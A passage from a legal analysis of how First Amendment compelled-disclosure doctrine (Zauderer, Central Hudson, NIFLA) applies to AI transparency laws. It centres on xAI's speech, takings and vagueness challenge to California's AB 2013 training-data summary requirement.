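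Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may also distinguish disclosures that tell users how a product works from those that imply it is harmful or undercut the company's own message. They do not present this as a formal rule, and it has clear exceptions. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule that made retailers warn customers about cell phone radiation. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court suggested that a state could publish figures it collected on how much of the public's donations professional fundraisers kept, even though such figures could reflect badly on the fundraisers.

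Whether a disclosure concerns the company's own conduct or someone else's is a poor test of whether it is commercial speech, though the Ninth Circuit relied on that distinction to reject Scope 3. Scope 2 emissions usually come from a power plant that another company owns, and the court let the state require companies to disclose those. The D.C. Circuit upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, even when the seller had never raised an animal. Other people's conduct can matter a great deal to a buyer. The better objection to Scope 3 is that companies often have to estimate the figures from industry averages, which raises doubts about accuracy and burden, but those are issues for the later tests.

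One possible distinction is between reporting a past fact and making a prediction. A company can look up last year's fuel use, but it has to exercise judgment to say how a future climate law might affect its profits. This distinction fits all six results except Scope 3 and *X Corp.*, and it is the most troubling one for AI laws that require developers to assess catastrophic risk. It cannot be absolute, though, because federal securities rules have long required public companies to describe the main risks they face. A court could distinguish those filings because they inform people who are deciding whether to buy shares, whereas SB 261 also covers private companies. If so, the link to a transaction matters more than whether the statement is a prediction, and a prediction about a product on sale might still be commercial speech.

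Koh argued that a report to the government intrudes less on speech than a message the company must deliver itself. *Riley* supports her argument, because the Court struck down a rule that made fundraisers give donors the figures in person, and it named publication by the state as a milder alternative. But the Ninth Circuit has not decided a case based on who receives the report. It applied strict scrutiny to the confidential child-safety reports and a lighter test to the drug reports, which Oregon posts online. Keeping a report confidential may reduce the harm of disclosure, but under *NetChoice* a state cannot count on confidentiality to avoid strict scrutiny.

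## What makes a disclosure factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome

If a court treats a required statement as commercial speech, the state must still satisfy *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*. Most disclosure laws survive under *Zauderer*, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold, while *Central Hudson* gives a judge more room to decide that the state required too much. A developer will therefore try to show that a disclosure fails one of *Zauderer*'s conditions, and judges disagree about what several of those conditions mean.

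### Where the two tests come from

The lenient test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer, advertised in newspapers to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. Ohio reprimanded him, partly because he had not mentioned that clients who lost might still owe court costs, which are separate from a lawyer's fees.

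The Court held that Ohio could not punish Zauderer for his accurate drawing of the device or for his legal advice, but it could punish him for leaving out the costs. Justice Byron White reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it informs consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a fact about its services. Ohio did not need a survey to prove that readers would confuse fees with costs, because the danger was obvious. White also refused to strike down disclosure rules merely because a milder rule might achieve the same purpose.

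Courts have drawn four conditions from Justice Byron White's opinion in *Zauderer*: a disclosure must be purely factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a government interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Justice William Brennan, who dissented in part, would have held Ohio to the stricter *Central Hudson* test.

That test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980). During the fuel shortage of 1973, New York ordered electric utilities to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity, and it extended the ban in 1977 after the shortage had eased. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Lewis Powell asked four questions:

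1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of deception? If not, the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest?
3. Does the rule directly advance that interest?
4. Is the rule no more extensive than necessary?

New York had a substantial interest in saving energy, and the ban directly advanced it because advertising raises demand. The state lost on the last question because the ban covered even advertisements for efficient products such as heat pumps, and New York had not shown that a narrower rule would fail. Powell suggested that the state might instead require advertisements to describe the efficiency and cost of the service.

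Powell suggested disclosure as a milder alternative to a ban. When the challenged law already requires disclosure, the milder alternative is usually a shorter disclosure. Suppose a state makes developers list every website in a training dataset so that customers can compare models. A developer could argue that the 20 largest sources and a general description would serve customers just as well. The state would have to answer that argument under *Central Hudson*, but a judge applying *Zauderer* would give it little weight.

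The state would not have to prove that its list was the shortest possible. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the Supreme Court relaxed the fourth question to require only a reasonable fit between a rule and its purpose. The full list would be vulnerable to challenge if it added much cost but little information customers could use.

Courts also disagree about how much proof the third question requires. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the Council for Responsible Nutrition objects that the Second Circuit let New York rely on "common sense" to defend its limits on selling weight-loss supplements to minors. The Second Circuit ruled in November 2025, and the trade group petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026, according to the Court's docket for *Council for Responsible Nutrition v. James* (2026). Being able to rely on common sense would help New York defend an AI disclosure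 whose benefits nobody has yet measured.

### Purely factual

A disclosure can fail the factual requirement by expressing an opinion or by being literally true but misleading. In *Foothills Christian Ministries v. Johnson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered a California rule that requires day care centers to tell parents that children are free to attend religious services of their choice. Three churches that wanted to run Christian preschools objected. The court found the notice purely factual because it correctly described California law, and because parents who changed their minds could always withdraw their children.

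California had promised not to act against a preschool with compulsory religious lessons if parents knew about the lessons before enrolling. NIFLA's *Brief of Amicus Curiae National Institute of Family and Life Advocates* (2026), from a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centers supporting the churches, reasonably replied that this made the notice false, since the state would not enforce the right the notice described. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 18, 2026, according to Religion Clause's *Certiorari Denied In Christian Day Care's Challenge to California's Licensing Requirements* (2026). That refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, but it leaves the decision binding in the Ninth Circuit.

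Statements that mix facts with judgment are harder to classify. JD Supra's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* notes that even a company that starts with facts about climate risk has to choose its assumptions, how far ahead to look and which risks are large enough to report. An AI company makes similar choices when it tests a model, and the score depends on which questions it asks and how much help it gives the model. Once the company states its method, the score is a fact about a completed test, but an estimate of how likely the model is to cause harm next year remains a judgment however carefully the company explains it.

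### How "uncontroversial" changed

*The Demise of Zauderer* (2019), a law review article, describes how courts once treated "uncontroversial" as meaning little more than "accurate." That changed when pregnancy centers won *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*, in the U.S. Supreme Court. The centers existed largely to persuade women not to have abortions, but California had required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost family planning services, including abortion, with a telephone number.

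In a 5–4 decision, Justice Clarence Thomas held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." He did not say whether either reason alone would have been enough. He added that the Court was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

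Justice Stephen Breyer correctly warned in dissent that this unexplained exception would invite lawsuits. Companies soon argued that a warning is controversial whenever scientists disagree about the danger, and three Ninth Circuit cases show how far the court accepts that argument.

The first concerned a Berkeley, California, requirement that retailers tell customers that carrying a switched-on cell phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The Ninth Circuit upheld the notice in 2017, reconsidered it after *NIFLA* and upheld it again by two votes to one in *CTIA* (2019). Courthouse News reported that Judge William Fletcher wrote that the notice did not make retailers "take sides in a heated political controversy" and that it repeated safety information the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already required in phone manuals.

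The court had evidence of disagreement about whether phone radiation is harmful at all, and it knew that the federal limits included a large safety margin. It did not have to settle that dispute because the notice, read literally, described the guidelines. Judge Michelle Friedland argued in dissent that customers would take the notice as a whole to mean that carrying a phone in a pocket was unsafe, which Berkeley had not tried to prove. A trial judge blocked the notice in 2020 on the separate ground that federal law preempted it.

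The other two cases arose under Proposition 65, a California law that requires businesses to warn people about chemicals on a state list of carcinogens. One of these chemicals is acrylamide, which forms when people fry, bake or roast starchy food. The usual warning said that acrylamide was "known" to California to cause cancer. The state cited studies in which it caused cancer in laboratory animals, and agencies that considered it a probable human carcinogen. The California Chamber of Commerce cited dozens of studies of people's diets that had found no consistent link, and California had exempted coffee from the warning. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped new lawsuits over missing acrylamide warnings on food. It agreed that the warning was controversial because scientists disagreed, and misleading because an ordinary reader would not know the special legal meaning of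 "known." A district judge made the order permanent in May 2025.

In the glyphosate case, decided in 2023, the disagreement was mostly between public agencies. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified the weedkiller as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, but the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and regulators in other countries had concluded it was unlikely to cause cancer. California offered a longer warning that reported both the international agency's view and the EPA's. Two of the three judges still rejected it because its main message was that glyphosate is dangerous, which most regulators disagreed with.

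The glyphosate warning also failed *Central Hudson*. The majority thought that a misleading warning could not directly advance California's interest in public health, and that the state could publish its own view of glyphosate without making companies repeat it.

Accuracy alone does not easily explain why the phone and glyphosate decisions came out differently, since both disclosures correctly reported what an official body had said. The better explanation is that nobody disputed the content of the FCC's guidelines, while the international agency's finding was a minority view on a scientific question. A state therefore cannot make a disputed claim uncontroversial simply by attributing it to someone, which is a serious difficulty for any AI warning that begins with "some experts believe."

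In *Foothills*, the Ninth Circuit described controversy more narrowly, saying that a statement is controversial when it takes sides in a heated political dispute and makes the speaker deliver a message fundamentally at odds with its mission. Drawing on a 2025 Second Circuit decision about notices of employees' rights, the court added that a law's existence and contents are not controversial, even if the policy behind it is. This helps states that require notices about legal rights, but it does not help much with scientific claims, because *Foothills* involved none and the panel had no power to overrule the earlier cases.

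### Which government interests count

White wrote that Ohio's rule was reasonably related to "preventing deception of consumers," and judges still disagree about whether any other purpose is enough. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three approaches. Many courts apply *Zauderer* to factual disclosures that serve a wide range of purposes. Others start with *Central Hudson* and treat *Zauderer* as an exception to it. A minority of judges, and many businesses that challenge disclosure laws, would limit *Zauderer* to correcting misleading commercial speech.

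The D.C. Circuit chose the broad approach in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), in which meat companies challenged a federal rule requiring labels to show where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Although the companies had not misled anyone, the full court upheld the rule because origin labels had a long history, many shoppers wanted them, and the information could be useful during an outbreak of food poisoning. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, agreed with the result but wrote that a government needs more than an interest in informing consumers, since every disclosure informs them. The Second Circuit had reached a similar conclusion in 1996, when it blocked a Vermont label for milk from hormone-treated cows because the state had offered little more than consumer curiosity as a justification.

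Judge Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting in the meat case, would have kept *Zauderer* tied to the government's traditional power to fight fraud. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) endorses that view but concedes that many appeals courts have rejected it. In its brief, NIFLA goes further and would limit the test to a speaker's own advertising. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made related arguments against California's emissions reports, saying that they neither make a limited addition to something a company has chosen to say nor describe a product it offers.

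The narrow view has some support in the text of *Zauderer*, and the Supreme Court has applied the lenient test only to misleading advertising. But White's reasoning extends beyond such advertising. If a company has little interest in withholding facts about a product's price, it has no greater interest in withholding facts about the product's safety. Thomas's assurance in *NIFLA* about health and safety warnings also makes more sense if some of those warnings can be upheld when there is no deception to correct.

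The Supreme Court has avoided the question more than once. In *NIFLA*, it declined to decide which interests are sufficient. In December 2019, it refused to hear the phone industry's case on whether *Zauderer* extends beyond deception, according to SCOTUSblog's *CTIA* (2019). The Oregon drug-price case gives it another chance. Morgan notes that the justices ask for the federal government's views in only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive each term.

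Until the Supreme Court intervenes, the appeals courts' own precedents control. The Ninth Circuit accepts public health and safety as interests that can justify a required disclosure, and in *Foothills* it also accepted the protection of children. The Washington Legal Foundation complains that the Second Circuit has compared *Zauderer* to rational-basis review, the most forgiving test in constitutional law. The Second Circuit may soon have to apply *Zauderer* to a New York law that requires retailers to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A federal judge in Manhattan upheld the law in October 2025, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has told the Second Circuit that *Zauderer* cannot apply to it.

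A disclosure must also relate to what the speaker sells or provides. The pregnancy centers won partly because their required notice did not. The Ninth Circuit applied this requirement leniently in *Fresenius Medical Care Orange County, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). California had required a charity that helps kidney patients pay their insurance premiums to tell them each year about all their coverage options, including public insurance. The charity does not sell insurance, but the court thought the notice was related closely enough to its subsidies. The court also found it enough that the notice might discourage anyone from steering patients toward private insurance, although California's evidence of such steering had been seriously challenged. Both judges who decided the case are Trump appointees, so support for *Zauderer* is not limited to liberal judges.

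California still could not keep the notice requirement. The court struck down most of the surrounding law and concluded that the legislature would not have passed the requirement alone, since about 90 percent of the dialysis companies' patients already had public insurance.

### Unjustified or unduly burdensome

*NIFLA* also made the condition that a disclosure not be too burdensome stricter. A second California notice told visitors to unlicensed pregnancy centers that the facility had no medical license. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because the notice would have failed even under *Zauderer*. California had the burden of proof and had not shown that women mistook the centers for licensed clinics. Under the law, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would also have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

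Thomas wrote that a disclosure must address a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical" and must be no broader than reasonably necessary. The second requirement resembles the fourth *Central Hudson* question, even though White had declined to ask whether Ohio could have used a milder rule. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit relied on that requirement to block a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to fill 20 percent of any advertisement for sugary drinks. The city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work. A judge can therefore ask for a shorter disclosure under either test, although *Zauderer* gives less reason to do so when the text does not crowd out a company's own message. In *Foothills*, one posted sheet and a handout were not too burdensome.

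A harm can be potentially real before it happens, and states regulate nuclear plants and dams on that basis. If a developer argued that mass deaths caused by an AI model are "purely hypothetical" because none have occurred, it would be reading too much into the phrase. But a state would need evidence for the particular risk, such as tests in which models gave useful help with dangerous biology.

The cases offer much less guidance on the compliance problems that worry AI companies most. Unlike a notice on a billboard, a training-data summary takes up almost no space, but it could reveal a trade secret or require months of work. Courts could count these problems as burdens under *Zauderer*, but a developer would need evidence of what the law actually forced it to spend or reveal.

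### Six statements about an AI model

The hypothetical statements below are ordered from easiest to hardest to defend as mandatory disclosures. In each case, a state requires a developer to post the statement on its website, the statement is accurate as far as anyone can tell, and the court treats it as commercial speech and accepts public safety as a state interest.

| Required statement | Purely factual? | Uncontroversial? | Related to a sufficient interest? | Free of undue burden? | Would it survive *Central Hudson*? |
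|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dataset was collected from 2018 to 2025." | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| "The dataset includes copyrighted books." | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| "We tested this model for biological-weapons risks before release." | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| "The model correctly answered 62 of 100 questions about dangerous viruses." | Probably | Probably | Yes | **Doubtful** | **Doubtful** |
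| "We think this model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon." | **Doubtful** | **Doubtful** | Yes | Probably | **Doubtful** |
| "This model may cause mass casualties." | Probably not | No | Yes | **Doubtful** | Probably not |

The dates are easy to defend as facts, and the only weak point is the state's reason for requiring them. Kavanaugh's objection would apply if the state said only that people might like to know them, but the state could say that the dates tell customers how current the model's knowledge is. On the view that *Zauderer* covers only deception, even this harmless disclosure would be reviewed under *Central Hudson*, unless the developer had misled customers about the model's age. The judge in xAI's case applied *Central Hudson* to training-data summaries partly because they have so little in common with misleading advertising.

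A book can be under copyright whether or not training on it was legal. A statement that a developer trained on copyrighted books therefore resembles the notice in *Foothills*, which was factual even though it touched on a disputed subject, as copyright is in bitter litigation now. The statement would become much more controversial if the law made the developer write that it had used the books "without permission from their authors," because that wording implies wrongdoing. The burden would also grow if the state required every title instead of a yes or no.

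The third statement reports something the company did. Some developers may think such tests are pointless, but a company can disclose that it ran a test without endorsing it.

The test score is the first example for which the answer is doubtful. The number is accurate, but a reader who does not know how an ordinary biology student would score may conclude that the model is dangerous, or that it is safe. Friedland made a similar objection to the phone notice. Letting the developer add context would largely solve that problem. The state would still have to explain why the public needs the exact score, since publishing it could show a malicious user which model to choose. Under *Central Hudson*, a judge might ask whether a range would be enough.

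The fifth statement requires a judgment. If the company had already recorded that conclusion, the state could argue that it wanted only a historical fact, as Oregon did with drug makers' reasons for raising prices. That argument would be much weaker if the law made the company form an opinion it would not otherwise have formed. The statement is also scientifically controversial, because researchers disagree about how much a model's answers help someone without laboratory skills.

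Of the disclosures in the table, "This model may cause mass casualties" serves the most important purpose but is the least likely to survive a challenge. The word "may" makes the warning hard to disprove, but it is still a prediction rather than a fact. A state could point out that the heads of several leading AI companies signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Those companies would have trouble claiming that the warning is fundamentally at odds with their views. But signing a statement about AI in general does not show that a particular model is dangerous, and experts disagree about that as sharply as they did about glyphosate.

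The size of the possible disaster cannot make up for the missing facts under *Zauderer*. It would establish a substantial interest under *Central Hudson*, but the state would still have to show that the warning helps prevent the disaster and explain why it could not issue the warning itself.

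## The xAI case against California's training-data law

On December 29, 2025, three days before developers had to post their first training-data summaries under AB 2013, xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta in the federal court for the Central District of California. In its complaint, xAI called the act a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

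xAI claimed that AB 2013 unlawfully compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets without paying for them, and is too vague to follow. It brought no Commerce Clause claim, perhaps because the act covers only systems offered to Californians. The company has since become SpaceXAI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, but the case is still called *xAI v. Bonta*.

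### A lawsuit and a short summary

The day after it sued, xAI posted a training-data summary. Popular AI reports that the summary names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company described the summary as a precaution that revealed no trade secrets and warned that California might demand much more.

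OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries of their training data without suing. OpenAI's summary divides the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. Sokhansanj (2026) argued in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that if California accepts summaries this general, xAI will have trouble showing that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable.

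California argued that xAI had no standing to sue. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed because xAI had only partly complied and the state would not rule out enforcement. The state's Justice Department had also requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. California could probably have ended the case early by accepting xAI's summary as sufficient, but other developers could then have published just as little.

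### The speech ruling, step by step

Bernal heard argument on February 23, 2026, and refused a preliminary injunction on March 4. He first found that AB 2013 makes a company speak directly to the public, unlike a law that requires reports to a state agency. He reasoned that under *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's drug-price decision, such a law dictates the content of speech and generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. xAI won this step, so California's defense depended on whether the speech counted as commercial.

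xAI also argued that the act's exemptions for security, aviation and defense systems discriminate by viewpoint, which would make the act even harder to defend. In xAI's view, California had decided that the training data behind military models was important enough to keep secret, while the data behind creative-writing models was not. Sokhansanj considered this argument weak, and it is. The exemptions depend on a system's use, and a defense model and a poetry model do not represent two sides of a debate. The exemptions are more useful to xAI as evidence that legislators knew the summaries could reveal valuable information.

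The viewpoint argument is more serious when it concerns the law's purpose. According to a state senate analysis of the bill, transparency about training data "helps identify and mitigate biases." xAI argued that California was trying to influence Grok's answers by exposing the data behind them. Bernal replied that the harshest phrase xAI quoted, about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases," came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that the act does not regulate a model's output.

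Bernal's reply does not fully answer the milder sentence in the senate analysis. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed on appeal with 28 scholars and civil society groups, answers it better by explaining that "bias" in this field often means a flaw in the data. For example, a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes will make poor predictions for weekends. A state can want buyers to know about such flaws without caring about a model's politics.

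Bernal then found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide whether to use a model. In the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes at length, he gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it. He accepted that some people would use the summaries to avoid models they thought politically slanted, but saw that as only one of many possible uses.

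His reasoning comes close to the idea the Ninth Circuit rejected in *X Corp.*, that any information useful to customers is commercial speech. But training data, unlike the politics of a company's managers, is used to make the product.

Bernal then had to decide which commercial speech test to apply. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find that the summaries met the conditions of *Zauderer*, the lenient test, but he chose *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He cited *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), a case about advertisements for bankruptcy help, in which the Court noted that it had applied *Central Hudson* to advertising that was not inherently misleading. AB 2013 does not concern advertising. Strangely, the order describes *Zauderer* as the test that xAI wanted, although it is easier for the state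 to meet.

This choice is the most doubtful part of the ruling. The Ninth Circuit had held in *CTIA*, the case about phone radiation, that *Zauderer* can apply when nobody has misled customers, and trial judges in the circuit must follow that decision. Bernal could have argued that *CTIA* concerned safety while AB 2013 mainly informs shoppers, but he relied on the Supreme Court's caution instead.

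Applying *Central Hudson*, he thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he left open whether evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little help with important decisions, or that the act requires more than customers need. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood.

That conclusion gave xAI its best argument on appeal. Under *Central Hudson*, the state has to justify the law. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that the party with the burden of proof at trial also bears it at the preliminary injunction stage. If the evidence was too thin to show whether AB 2013 passes the test, California arguably should have lost. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports that xAI told the Ninth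 Circuit that Bernal had relied on speculation that California might someday prove its case.

### The appeal

xAI filed its opening brief in case No. 26-1591 in May 2026. Bernal paused the trial court proceedings, and the disclosure duty stayed in force. xAI argued that the only interest California had asserted before Bernal was "consumer curiosity," which even he did not think would usually be enough.

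California answered in July that the summaries give customers facts they can use to compare products, which it called "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It asked for a less demanding test than strict scrutiny and pointed out that xAI had not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. It also argued that the summaries help people identify possible sources of a system's biases. That is a good reason to want them, but xAI could quote it to support its viewpoint argument.

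The reported outside briefs favor California. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about products reach the public (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The group might have been expected to side with a company resisting compelled speech. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, also joined a brief defending the law.

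Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology goes further and asks the court to apply *Zauderer*, comparing the summaries to ingredient labels. xAI had argued that the summaries cannot be commercial speech because it has no economic reason to publish them. The group convincingly replies that drug makers would also prefer not to disclose dangerous interactions, yet courts treat those disclosures as commercial speech. Its claim that the Supreme Court in *Moody* extended *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertising is much weaker, because the Court cited the test without deciding how broadly it applies.

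The brief also lists public health, child safety and privacy among the state's interests. According to the brief, parents care whether their children's chatbots learned from datasets known to contain child sexual abuse material, but they would learn little about that from a summary that mentions only public internet data. This is a problem for California's whole defense, because if a vague summary satisfies the act, compliance is easy but may not serve these interests. Requiring enough detail to serve them would make xAI's complaints about burden and trade secrets more plausible.

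xAI argues that customers care about how well a model performs, not what went into it, and that its "model cards," which report test results, are more useful. That may be true for many buyers, but a test score can't tell an illustrator whether Grok might have trained on her drawings. A summary could at least give her a source and a range of dates to check. In its September reply brief, xAI said that even a partial list of sources could show its rivals what data to collect.

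Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard the case on November 18. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Bernal's reasoning is weakest here, since almost any fact about a company could help someone decide whether to use its products. California's safest answer would be that it may require facts about the product and its inputs, but not the developer's opinions. That limit would protect most of AB 2013, but it would be less helpful to a state that wanted a developer's judgment of how dangerous its model is.

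The Supreme Court may still review *Stolfi*, on which Bernal relied heavily, and could change the governing law before or after the panel rules. The panel might wait for the Supreme Court or rest its ruling on *CTIA* and other precedents that predate *Stolfi*. It had announced no decision by early December.

### When disclosure takes a trade secret

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A trade secret is a kind of property that exists only while others do not know it. California could return computers it seized from xAI, but it could not make competitors forget a published list of xAI's data sources. xAI could still train on the data after publication, but it would lose the advantage of being the only company that knew which data to use.

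The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its research on the safety of its pesticides, which it had to do before it could sell them. Federal law allowed the agency to use some of that research when it considered competitors' products and to disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Whether disclosure amounted to a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the research:

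- **Before October 1972**, the law made no promise of secrecy, so disclosure took nothing.
- **From then until September 1978**, the law promised to protect research that a company marked as secret, so disclosure could be a taking.
- **After September 1978**, Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose the research and submitted it anyway, so disclosure was not a taking.

The timing of xAI's releases also affects its claim. The governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, but the act covers systems released since January 2022. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the signing, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025. Its claim is stronger for the first two models, because it released the later two knowing that California would require a summary. Even for the first two, California had made xAI no specific promise like the one Monsanto received, so xAI relies on the general protection of state and federal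 trade-secret laws.

xAI's more ambitious theory is that disclosure is automatically a taking, whatever the company expected. It relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land. Publishing a secret, xAI argues, also destroys the owner's right to keep others out. The argument has some force, but in *Monsanto* the Court considered the same loss and still weighed the company's expectations.

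xAI also argues that AB 2013 serves no public purpose because competitors are its main beneficiaries. *Monsanto* is a serious obstacle here too. The Court held that letting rivals benefit from Monsanto's research could serve the public by reducing duplicate work and increasing competition.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more helpful to xAI. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give it each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and the state could publish the lists if doing so might reduce health risks. The full First Circuit ruled for the companies. The lead opinion applied the same kinds of factors as *Monsanto* and found that the lists would make the companies' recipes much easier to copy. The opinion required the state to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before destroying valuable secrets.

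The comparison between training data and ingredients therefore helps California on the speech claim, because it makes the summaries look like ordinary commercial speech. But it helps xAI on the trade-secret claim, because *Reilly* shows that an ingredient list can be a trade secret, and xAI used the comparison when it argued that claim before Bernal. A summary that mentions licensed text and public websites is less detailed than the ranked list Massachusetts wanted for every brand, and more like a label that lists "natural flavors."

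A state might reply that the company agreed to disclosure by choosing to sell there, as Monsanto did after 1978. The Supreme Court limited that argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). It held that selling an ordinary product, in that case raisins, is not a special benefit that the government can offer in exchange for property, and it distinguished raisins from the dangerous pesticides in *Monsanto*. AB 2013 covers chatbots and image generators whether or not they are dangerous, so California would have trouble relying on *Monsanto*. A state defending a frontier safety law could more plausibly argue that the models it regulates are dangerous, as pesticides are.

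Bernal did not have to settle these questions because xAI had not shown that it owned a relevant secret. xAI described in detail how it protects its data, including confidentiality agreements and limits on which employees can see each dataset, but said much less about what made the data special. In its motion, it illustrated the value of unusual sources with a hypothetical developer of legal AI that might use less obvious websites. In its complaint, it conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use," and did not allege that its datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals."

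xAI can try again with specific evidence, filed under seal because a company cannot describe a secret in a public complaint. Courts routinely accept sealed filings, and xAI cited orders in other cases that protected AI training data from disclosure. It would need to identify, for example, a group of sources that its rivals do not use, and then show that a "high-level summary" would have to reveal them.

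Even then, xAI might get money rather than an order blocking the law. The Constitution forbids taking property without compensation, but the Supreme Court explained in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that a court should not stop a taking if the owner has an adequate way to get paid afterward. xAI replies that AB 2013 offers no compensation. It cites a 2023 Eighth Circuit decision that let drug makers seek an injunction against a Minnesota law requiring them to give away insulin, because they would otherwise have had to sue for payment repeatedly. xAI might need only one suit, although a court would have difficulty valuing the secret.

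### How detailed is a "high-level summary"?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot understand what it requires, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts insist on more precision when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure of the rules may say less than the law allows. Under AB 2013, however, the main danger is that a nervous developer may disclose more than the law requires.

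xAI complained that it could not tell whether its summary should be "100 words or 100 pages." The table tests that complaint against the act's twelve topics, which it numbers in the statute's order.

| Topic | Answer the act requires | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | A summary | Whether a category such as "public websites" is enough |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | A description | Whether one general sentence is enough |
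| 3. Number of data points | A range, or an estimate for datasets that change | What counts as one data point |
| 4. Types of data points | The types of labels, or general characteristics if there are none | Little |
| 5–8. Whether the data include protected works, purchased or licensed sets, personal information or aggregate consumer information | Yes or no | Whether one answer can cover all the datasets |
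| 9. Cleaning or other processing | Yes or no, with the purpose | How specific the purpose must be |
| 10–11. When the developer collected the data and first used them | Dates | Little |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes or no | Little |

Most of the topics are fairly clear and require less sensitive information than xAI suggests. The company says its secrets are the sources and size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. But the act lets it give the size as a range and requires it to disclose the purpose of any cleaning, not the method. In its motion, xAI objects to several of the yes-or-no items only if they require more than a yes or no. The main dispute is therefore over the first topic, the sources.

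Bernal found the list precise enough. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" easily throughout its complaint, and that the Ninth Circuit has upheld standards with no list of factors. The comparison with those standards is not entirely fair to xAI, because a list of factors usually guides an official's decision, while AB 2013's list specifies what a company must write. Under the act, the summary is also "not limited to" the twelve topics, so a developer that covers all twelve still cannot be certain that it has complied. California could remove most of this doubt by announcing that the twelve topics are enough, but the Attorney General had issued no guidance as of January 2026, when Sokhansanj was writing.

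The act is also ambiguous about which data it covers. It requires documentation of data used to "train" a system, but the summary must describe datasets used in the system's "development," which xAI considers a much larger group. Bernal wanted evidence of how the industry uses the two words. He also declined to decide whether a developer must describe systems it has licensed from others, because xAI had not said that it had licensed any.

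The vagueness claim also weakens the takings claim, because xAI cannot easily prove that AB 2013 will force it to reveal secrets while arguing that nobody knows what the act requires. California has told the Ninth Circuit that general descriptions are enough, so it would have trouble penalizing a developer for providing only that.

### What each ruling would mean for frontier safety laws

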